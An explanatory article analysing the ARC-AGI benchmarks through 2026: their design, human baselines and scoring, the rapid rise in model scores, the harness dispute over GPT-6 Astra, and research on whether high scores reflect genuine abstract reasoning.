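The larger budget used about 172 times as much computation to solve 12 more puzzles. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

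The costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first published figure for the smaller budget, $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. In 2025, ARC Prize used the prices of other OpenAI models to estimate costs of $200 and $20,000 per puzzle for the two budgets. The table gives the December 2025 revision. At any of these prices, using o3 cost more than paying a person.

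OpenAI did not explain how o3 worked. ARC Prize's best guess was that it searched through many chains of reasoning while a second model judged which looked promising. If so, o3 performed a kind of program search in which the programs were instructions in ordinary language. Such instructions can express almost anything, but a computer can't run them and check the result against the demonstrations, so the search would depend on the second model's judgement.

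OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize provides them for that purpose, but it had no version without this training to test, so nobody outside OpenAI knew how much the training helped. Even with the larger computing budget, the preview failed to solve about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, including some that people find straightforward. ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks but said that o3 was not AGI. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

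ARC-AGI-1 was by then approaching saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. This was not due to o3 alone, since a large combination of cheap contest entries could solve 81% of the private puzzles. In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and in July it verified 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI itself reported 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra. On a set of 100 puzzles, the highest and lowest of these three scores differ by one puzzle.

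Reasoning seems to have mattered more than model size. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest language models as of March 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without a reasoning stage.

### What makes ARC-AGI-2 harder

Chollet had started work on a successor in late 2021, long before o3. One reason was an analysis of the 2020 contest. The winner solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly through brute-force search. Almost half of the benchmark could therefore be solved with a lot of computing and very little abstraction. The four contests up to 2024 also used the same 100 private puzzles and reported about 10,000 scores to the teams. Teams could learn a little about the hidden puzzles from each score by changing their program and seeing whether the result went up.

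For the new version, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, kept the format but removed every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved. The new puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas in each. *ARC-AGI-1* puzzles mostly need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 puzzles make rules interact in several ways:

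- Several rules apply at once. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each into a hole of the same shape.
- Each step depends on the one before. In another, the position of each object follows from where the previous one ended up, so there is no shortcut to the final grid.
- The context changes the rule. Shapes may have to be stacked on the left or the right, depending on the colour of their outlines.
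- Some objects are symbols. One puzzle includes coloured rectangles with holes in them, which serve as a key. A shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

A comparable version of the earlier example might have red move towards blue if the grid contains a green cell and away from blue otherwise, then change colour according to how far it has moved. Each of these rules is simple, but a search has to find all of them before it can reproduce any demonstration correctly. The reasoning models of early 2025 looked for symmetries and other visual patterns in the symbol puzzles but failed to treat the symbols as standing for something else.

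People also took longer on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. In the tests for ARC-AGI-2, they took 2.7 minutes on average to complete a puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* gives rougher figures with a wider gap, about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

### What "solved by at least two people" means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. The claim rests on tests it held in San Diego between November 2024 and May 2025 with 407 members of the public. They worked alone at computers for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for each correct solution. They came from many occupations, and their performance had no clear relationship with their jobs or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles.

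ARC Prize included a puzzle in the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it in no more than two attempts each. Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten people tried each of the final puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a shorter account of the same tests, gives an average of nine or ten people per puzzle. The 100% figure therefore results from the selection rule. It means that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle without training, not that any one person solved them all.

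The average person did much worse. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark in March, it reported an average score of 60% for its human panel. The later paper reports that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted in the final selection, or 75% when it groups the results by puzzle. Any puzzle that someone looked at for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so a person who looked briefly at a hard one and moved on was counted as having failed. The averages therefore probably somewhat understate what people can do when they persist.

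Every puzzle in a set can be solved by at least two people even if the average person fails many of them. Suppose nine people try each puzzle and each has an independent 60% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is 99.6%. A model that scores 80% would therefore beat the average participant's 60% but still fail many puzzles that at least two participants solved.

ARC Prize also reports that the human answers cost $17 per puzzle. Most of that was the fee for attending, and the organisation believes $2 to $5 would be closer to the true minimum.

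### From 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2

No AI system initially did well on the new puzzles. On 14 May 2025 the best models, including the released o3, scored 3%, or about four of the 120 semi-private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. OpenAI's o3 preview had an estimated score of 4% at its smaller budget.

| Date | System | Kind of result | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
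|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC | contest winner, private set | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | commercial model, verified by ARC Prize | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | commercial model with added software, verified by ARC Prize | 54% | about $31 |

NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, won the 2025 contest with a fairly small language model, large numbers of artificial puzzles and test-time training. Its system had to solve 240 puzzles in 12 hours on four graphics processors, with a budget of about $50. It scored well below Claude Opus 4.5 but cost less than a tenth as much per puzzle.

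The 54% in the table came from a refinement loop. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) consider this method the main advance of 2025. The system proposes a solution, tests it on the demonstration pairs, uses the errors to improve it and repeats this until the solution works on every pair. In the example, a first draft might move red to the right. This fails on the third pair, so the next draft moves red towards blue. Berman's system refines instructions written in ordinary language. Another, by Eric Pang, refines Python programs and saves useful pieces of them in a library for later puzzles.

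Greenblatt's system had already repaired faulty programs in this way, but the models of late 2025 were much better at using the feedback. The company Poetiq built a harness that runs such a loop around a commercial model. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Poetiq reports that Claude Opus 4.5 does about as well in the same harness, for around $60 per puzzle. The loop can't correct an error that the demonstrations don't reveal. If a draft puts red in the second cell from blue's end, it still gets all three pairs right, and the loop stops with the wrong rule.

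Reasoning models can also refine an answer without a harness, by checking and revising it within a single chain of reasoning. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. The shorter run shows that most of the extra reasoning was unnecessary for that puzzle, but on harder puzzles longer reasoning gives the model more chances to notice a mistake.

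By July 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was above 90%, which exceeds the 85% target for the contest's grand prize. Commercial models cannot win the prize, because entries must run without internet access and for about $2.50 per puzzle. In January, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy, while human-like efficiency still required new scientific ideas.

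Part of the rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of ARC-like puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models' training has covered both benchmarks in this or a similar way, intentionally or not, but it cannot tell how much this has raised their scores.

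## ARC-AGI-3 and learning unfamiliar games without instructions

Practice on imitation puzzles helps most when the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is designed to make such practice less useful. Its 135 small video games come without stated rules or goals, and the hidden games are made to work differently from the published ones. The games also test whether a player can decide what to try in order to learn how a game works, which grid puzzles can't test because their demonstration pairs supply all the evidence.

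### A game as a player meets it

The screen shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The names of the controls reveal little about what they do. ARC Prize's *Task wa30*, the page for one public game, uses names such as "spacebar", "click" and "undo". After each action, the game shows a new grid or a short animation and then waits for the next action, so quick reflexes don't help.

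The player has to work out which shapes respond to the keys, which are obstacles and what counts as winning. The clearest sign of success is that the next level begins. The public game tu93, an example in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, starts as a maze. Later levels add guards and then moving patrols, so a player who has learned to get through the maze must also work out how the guards behave.

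Every game has at least six levels, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*. The first is a tutorial that random key presses sometimes complete, with a probability of 1 in 355 in the game ls20. For other levels, the designers wanted random play to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Later levels are meant to be harder because they combine several mechanics, and the designers rejected games whose later levels only made the same task bigger.

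The games rely on the same core knowledge as the earlier puzzles, plus intuitive physics such as gravity and bouncing. They contain no letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize doesn't publish the games' working titles, because a title could reveal the goal. To check that two games were different enough, the team asked whether one program that solved both could be at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games probably had too much in common.

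Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones for people and machines.

### The four abilities

The designers wanted to test four abilities. Exploration means acting to get information, for example by pressing each key once in a maze to see what it does. Modelling means turning the resulting observations into rules that predict what the next action will do, such as "this key moves the blue block until it hits something". ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 already tested modelling, but they supplied the observations to the solver.

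Goal-setting means deciding what to aim for without being told. For example, the player might guess that an unusually coloured cell is the exit. Planning and execution mean finding a series of actions that reaches the goal and changing it when something unexpected happens.

A system needs all four abilities to finish the harder levels. If it predicts every movement correctly but mistakes a decoration for the exit, it still fails. A tester can't tell from the final score which ability was missing and has to study the record of the moves.

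### How the score works

ARC Prize scores systems by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares how many actions a system and a person needed to complete a level of a game that neither had seen before. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can do any amount of reasoning or calculation between moves without losing points.

For each level that the system completes, the formula at launch was:

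level score = (human actions / machine actions)², with a maximum of 1

In April 2026 ARC Prize raised the maximum to 1.15. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, the results are:

| Machine's actions | Human actions / machine actions | Score at launch | Score under the revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 100% | 115% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

The last row is theoretical because ARC Prize, to limit costs, stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. The cutoff here would be 50 actions, so a system that needed 100 would score zero.

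Later levels count more toward a game's score, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second, and so on. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so the first level, a tutorial, makes up less than 5% of the score and the last level almost 29%. A system that matches the human baseline on the first five levels but never completes the sixth scores 15/21, or 71%. The overall score is the average over all games.

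RHAE is a rough but computable version of Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency. Each action gives the player some information, so a player who needs few actions has learned from little experience. Unlike Chollet's formula, RHAE does not adjust for prior knowledge. It relies instead on games designed to make such knowledge useless.

Critics complained at the launch that squaring made the scores hard to interpret. A score of 1% could come from a system that completes every level with ten times as many actions as a person, or from one that plays perfectly but completes almost no levels. Chollet replied that the formula is meant to discount brute force and reward success on the harder levels. He added that it follows a standard robotics measure that scores a robot by how direct its route was.

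The limit on actions removes most of this ambiguity for very low scores. A system that completed every level just before ARC Prize stopped it would score 4%, so a system that scores below 1% must have completed very few levels, or only early ones, which carry little weight. Higher scores are still ambiguous. A score of 25% could mean that a system completed every level with twice as many actions as a human, or that it played efficiently but got stuck early in most games.

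The limit itself also drew complaints. Chollet said that it makes practically no difference to the score. A system that gets stuck on a level loses at most 4% of the score available for that level, though presumably it also loses the chance to try later levels.

### Which human sets the baseline

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and tried about nine games each. About ten people usually played each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two players completed every level on their first attempt.

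The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from the selection rule, as it does for ARC-AGI-2. Players completed the public games in only 42% of attempts (145 of 342, summing ARC Prize's figures for all 25 games). All ten players who tried r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among the ten players. The claim "humans 100%, AI below 1%" therefore compared two different measures. The human figure was the share of games that at least two people had completed, while the machine figure measured efficiency against one of the best players. The news site The Decoder pointed out in its report on the launch that people and machines were not on the same scale. A LessWrong forum user, momom2, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives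 an impressive result.

Chollet replied that the players were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas many AI benchmarks compare machines with people who have doctorates. He added that the second-best player still used considerably more actions than necessary. Both points suggest that ordinary people could reach the baseline, but a typical player would still have scored well below 100%.

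In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the scoring baseline from the second-best player to the median player. It had found at least one level in which an early choice, made before the player could know which option was better, ruled out the shortest solution. Under the more demanding original baseline, one unlucky guess could largely determine the score for that level. ARC Prize's September report on Astra therefore refers to a median, while the original report in March referred to the second-best player.

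The other change raised the maximum score for each level. Suppose a game has five levels, and a system takes far fewer actions than the baseline on the first four but 11 instead of 10 on the last. It would have scored 94% under the old rule. The new rule lets the surplus from the first four levels offset the shortfall on the last, so the system scores 100%, which is still the maximum for a whole game.

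ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines. The best launch score was 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) in the original version of *ARC-AGI-3* and is 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) in the revised version.

ARC Prize takes the median separately for each level, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, whose examples count only the players who completed that level. On hard levels, the "median human" is therefore the median of the minority who succeeded. When the number of players is even, the slower of the two in the middle sets the baseline. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, so the slower of them sets its baseline, as under the old rule.

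ARC Prize's public data give a rough estimate of an average participant's score. Ten people played each of five public games, and the data show how far each player got. If every player had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been about 67%. The real average must be lower, because some players were slower than the baseline, and it is probably lower still on the hidden games. Even after the revision, a score of 100% is well above what a typical person would get.

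The human baseline was easier to beat because ARC Prize paid people for completing games, not for using fewer actions. Players had little reason to stop and plan when trying another key was quicker.

### Results from March to November 2026

Before the launch, ARC Prize ran a 30-day contest in the summer of 2025 with three public and three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, kept a map of the states it had encountered and scored 6.71%. Both relied on searching widely to find a winning combination by chance, an approach the squared formula is designed to penalise.

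At the launch in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Grok 4.20 scored 0%. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives later results from ARC Prize's *Results*, except Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, which come from ARC Prize's detailed report on that model.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
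| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| early September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% (Standard harness), 99.9% (Provider Adapter harness) |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

If the Provider Adapter score counts, ARC-AGI-3 reached saturation in about six months, faster than either of its predecessors.

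ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 seem to measure different things. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles but did poorly on ARC-AGI-3's games. Among smaller models, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (81.7% and 83.9%) but very different ones on ARC-AGI-3 (2.55% and 72.44%). A model that can find a rule in the examples it is given may still be bad at collecting its own evidence. Some of the difference could also come from the harness, which the results table doesn't specify.

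Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. These figures presumably describe the runs with the Provider Adapter, since a system that beat the median on 96% of all levels would score far more than 62.7%. ARC Prize also observed that Astra modelled games by writing down their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves.

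ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
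| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, although it usually raises the cost. A model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves, and every move requires another call to the model.

The best Standard run cost about $475 per game, averaged over 55 games, and the best Provider Adapter run cost about $342. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 to $21 per game, most of it for attending. Astra used actions more efficiently than people did but cost at least 15 times as much per game.

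### The original rule against harnesses

The dispute over Astra's two scores stems from ARC Prize's decision at the launch to rule out harnesses on the official leaderboard. It wanted to measure how a model copes with a task that nobody has prepared it for. ARC Prize told every model, in the same short prompt, that it was playing a game, should try to win, and would see its whole reply again on the next turn. It gave the models no tools, though it couldn't tell whether a commercial model was using tools on its developer's computers.

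It had reasons to distrust harnesses. It released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on them means. It also hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then tested the harnesses on all of them. One harness, from Duke University, lets a model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35.

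*ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that success on games the engineers had seen doesn't carry over to games they hadn't. The example doesn't quite show that, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The harness helped enormously with one of these unseen games and not at all with the other, which is the public game that people completed least often. The harness evidently did more than encode solutions to the three known games, though its help was unreliable.

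Critics said people had an unfair advantage because language models receive numbers instead of a picture, as with the grid puzzles. The tr87 result from the same experiment shows that a model can play from the numbers if it handles them well. Chollet replied, partly as a joke, that for a completely equal test, robots could come to the testing centre and use the keyboard, mouse and screen, which would be far harder for current AI.

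Other people who tried the public games complained that they had no idea what to do. Chollet replied that the human testers had no training or briefing either, and that enough of them worked it out. Withholding the instructions seems fair, because players then have to explore and set their own goals, and ARC Prize gave people and machines the same information. It is harder to justify denying the machines a memory, since the human testers could use their own.

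### What each harness lets the model remember

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Standard harness as one that carries forward notes selected by the model. Between moves, the model loses the reasoning behind its last action, except for what it wrote in its notes. For example, if it inferred on move 12 that a guard turns left at walls but didn't write this down, it would have to infer it again.

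The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the record gets too long, the system condenses it. The model can therefore build on its earlier work without having to guess which details will matter.

Astra's lower score with the Standard harness seems to reflect what it forgot between moves much more than an inability to work out the games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. When Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning effort with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

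OpenAI's table of results lists only Astra's higher score, 99.9%. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the harness used for that score changes two settings to match real-world use more closely and that neither change specifically targets ARC-AGI-3. The table lists 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW objects that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. Hacker News commenter intenex quotes a note on the scorecard estimating that Sol would get about 30% with the newer harness, which would be the fair comparison for Astra's 99.9%. Astra is far ahead in both comparisons, but by less than in OpenAI's table.

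Live Science calls the adapter proprietary and says rival developers have no access to it. TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both may be partly right. Any customer can probably switch these features on for an OpenAI model, but a competitor's model can't use reasoning that OpenAI stores in its own format.

Journalists also noticed that an early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, described the changing figures as "benchmaxxing", which means repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves. There may be a simpler explanation, since the two numbers match Astra's results at maximum and at high reasoning effort, and OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort. Reporting the best of several runs favors the developer, but it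 made little difference here because every reported Provider Adapter run scored above 96%.

The case for the Standard score is that every model works under the same conditions. If each developer brings its own software, a higher score may come from a better model or from better software. TNW reports that with a harness from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level, without any change to the model. On the unofficial ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard, where developers report their own results, a harness called Tycho reached 100% on the public games in July 2026.

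The case for the Provider Adapter score is that the Standard harness handicaps models in a way that has little to do with intelligence. It discards a model's reasoning after every move, while a person playing one of these games would remember theirs, and a developer using a model for a long job would keep its reasoning too. Keeping that reasoning adds no knowledge of mazes or guards. ARC Prize itself predicted in March that the best general ideas from harnesses would eventually become part of commercial models, as happened when OpenAI built step-by-step reasoning into o1.

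The Provider Adapter score seems the better measure of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do, because people keep their memories during the test and the adapter supplies a general form of memory without a strategy for playing. The Standard score is better for comparing models with each other. It also measures skill at choosing what to write down, which matters in any job too long to fit in a model's memory.

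ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels, though it doesn't regard even the higher one as proof of AGI. Its general results table still has only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. The table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which must come from the Provider Adapter, so the scores of 97% to 100% from October and November probably depend on similar software. Comparing them with the scores below 1% from March would therefore not separate the models' progress from the effect of giving them a better memory.

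## Whether an ARC score measures general abstract reasoning

Until 2026, low ARC scores served mainly as evidence that machines lack an ability that people have. This gap argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Ordinary people solve these tasks with little prior knowledge.
- Machines do not.
- The tasks require abstraction, which means finding what a few examples have in common and applying it to a new case.
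- So machines lack general abstract reasoning.

The best models of late 2026 score above 90% on all three benchmarks, at least with a harness that preserves their reasoning between moves, so it is no longer true that machines fail these tasks. Their scores are evidence of general abstract reasoning but don't prove it. The argument from failure assumes that anything with this ability would solve the tasks. Inferring the ability from success requires a different assumption, that nothing without it could solve them. A model may have another way to solve them, just as someone who recites an eye chart perfectly may have memorised it. A high score is stronger evidence of the ability if other ways of getting it are difficult.

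Inferring from a low ARC score that a model can't reason abstractly also has a weakness, because the model may have failed for another reason. A person with perfect eyesight fails the eye chart if they don't know the alphabet. A model might likewise find the right rule but misread the test grid or make a mistake writing out the answer.

### Intended rules and shortcuts

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied whether models that solve such puzzles find the rule the designer had in mind. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles in the ARC format that cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The team asked three reasoning models from 2025 to give the output grid and state the rule in words. Human annotators then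 judged whether each rule was the one the designer intended, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong.

In one puzzle the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 stated this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so a rule that depends on them doesn't capture the abstract pattern. In the earlier example with red as 2 and blue as 1, "move the larger number until it touches the smaller one" gives the right answer, but it fails if blue is 3 instead.

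The table shows how often each solver got the grid right, and how often the models output the intended rule when given images. All three models could run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids, from numbers | Correct grids, from images | Intended rules, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
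| People | not tested | 73.0% | incomplete data |

When given the puzzles as numbers, o3 did slightly better than people. But for about 27% of the grids it got right, the rule it stated was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% for people. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini and about 19% for Claude. These results weaken the assumption that only abstraction can solve the puzzles, although o3 did state the intended rule for almost three-quarters of its correct grids.

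The comparison with people is less secure. The annotators couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids, and nobody had collected rules for incorrect grids. People also saw pictures, while the models received numbers, and people given lists of digits might look for numerical patterns too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, although the two were consistent in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

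When given the puzzles as images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so a low score understated how much they had understood. Even when given the puzzles as numbers, o3 solved only 47% of those that involve cleaning up a pattern, against 89% for people, but it beat people at counting, by 80% to 61%. Counting puzzles often need only a small output grid, whereas cleaning up a pattern means reproducing almost the whole input. Some failures are evidently errors in writing out a large grid, which are weak evidence about abstraction.

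### Using the same rule in different ways

A person who understands a puzzle can usually do more with its rule than produce one output grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested models on five other uses of the rules behind the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The model has to write the rule as a Python program, judge whether five new input-output pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

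Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points for each model. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time.

Errors compound over five tests, which explains part of the fall. They compounded less than independent errors would, because puzzles that were easy in one test tended to be easy in the others. The team also ran most models at low reasoning effort.

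Models sometimes wrote a correct program but failed another test of the same rule, which shows that a model can state a rule correctly and still not apply it. In those cases, their wrong answers agreed with their own program only 21% of the time. A low figure is unsurprising, since a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. Each test took place in a separate conversation, so the model may have inferred a different rule each time. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both runs.

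The results show that one correct grid is weak evidence that a model has a rule it can use reliably. They don't establish a gap between machines and people, because the team didn't give the five tests to ordinary people. Writing the program was the hardest test for the models on the new puzzles, and most people who can solve an ARC puzzle can't write Python.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, measured reliability more directly. They generated 1,600 new puzzles and gave each one ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. With the same chance of success on every grid and independent errors, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have mastered some rules and only partly grasped others. The study included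 only models with downloadable weights, so it doesn't show how the leading commercial models would do, and it reports no human results.

The same study found some evidence of abstraction. After Qwen3.5-27B read a puzzle's examples, its internal activity was usually more similar for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for puzzles with different operations. This held in 73% of comparisons at the layer where the pattern was clearest, compared with 50% expected by chance, and in about 72% when the team compared only puzzles that looked alike. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses this structure to find its answers.

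### Seeing or reasoning

Another objection to the gap argument is that machines failed because they perceived the puzzles poorly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, using three sets of visual puzzles similar to ARC. A model first described each picture separately in words, so it couldn't find the rule at that stage by comparing pictures. It then tried to solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the pictures.

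Models did much better this way than when they worked from the pictures alone. A weak model given a strong model's descriptions did almost as well as the strong model working alone. The team read through the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to errors of perception, such as not recognising an object.

This matters for the premise that the tasks require abstraction, because it suggests that failing them doesn't necessarily show a lack of it. But the separation was incomplete, because the team told the describing model to look for features that people naturally notice, such as objects and shapes. Deciding which features matter is part of abstraction, so the instructions may have supplied some of it. The study also didn't use ARC-AGI itself, and the official tests usually give models numbers instead of pictures.

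Giving a model the grid as numbers doesn't entirely remove the problem. A model that receives the grid row by row has to work out which cells are above one another, while a person looking at the picture sees this at once. Wang and colleagues point out that people find the puzzles far harder as lists of numbers. The premise that ordinary people solve these tasks easily therefore applies to the pictures, and the usual comparison with models gives people the format that suits them.

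If a model is poor at recognising objects, its failure on ARC shows that it lacks something people have, but not that it lacks the ability to reason. A test of humanlike intelligence can arguably still require object recognition fairly, since it is among the core knowledge priors, but Chollet himself recommended comparing only systems with similar priors.

ARC also tests a narrower range of abilities than the word "general" implies. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes perceptual abstraction from conceptual abstraction, which groups things by properties that aren't visible, such as their purpose. It places ARC much closer to the perceptual kind and argues that science and mathematics depend on the conceptual kind. If this is right, an ARC score, high or low, does not settle whether a system can reason abstractly about,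 say, evidence for a theory.

### Small programs that solve some of the puzzles

Several small systems have solved many ARC puzzles without anything that resembles general intelligence. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a neural network that repeatedly revises its own answer. It has 7 million adjustable weights, less than 0.01% as many as some of the language models it beat, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC is even smaller, with 76,000 weights, and trains from scratch on each puzzle separately. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle.

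In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated solving the puzzles as turning one image into another. They trained their model, VARC, only on ARC data, and it scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, Case and Danger's program for solving ARC puzzles without a neural network. AlexNot searches for the simplest set of instructions that accounts for a puzzle's examples, guided by pattern detectors based on core knowledge. A person can read every step of its reasoning. It solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set (13.33%), using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035.

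None of these systems can hold a conversation or plan a trip. A variant of AlexNot can work outside grids, recovering equations from noisy measurements of real processes, but its creators had to adapt it to do so. A score of 45% or 60% on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't require general abstract reasoning. A score of 95% on ARC-AGI-2, which is far beyond any of these systems, might still require it.

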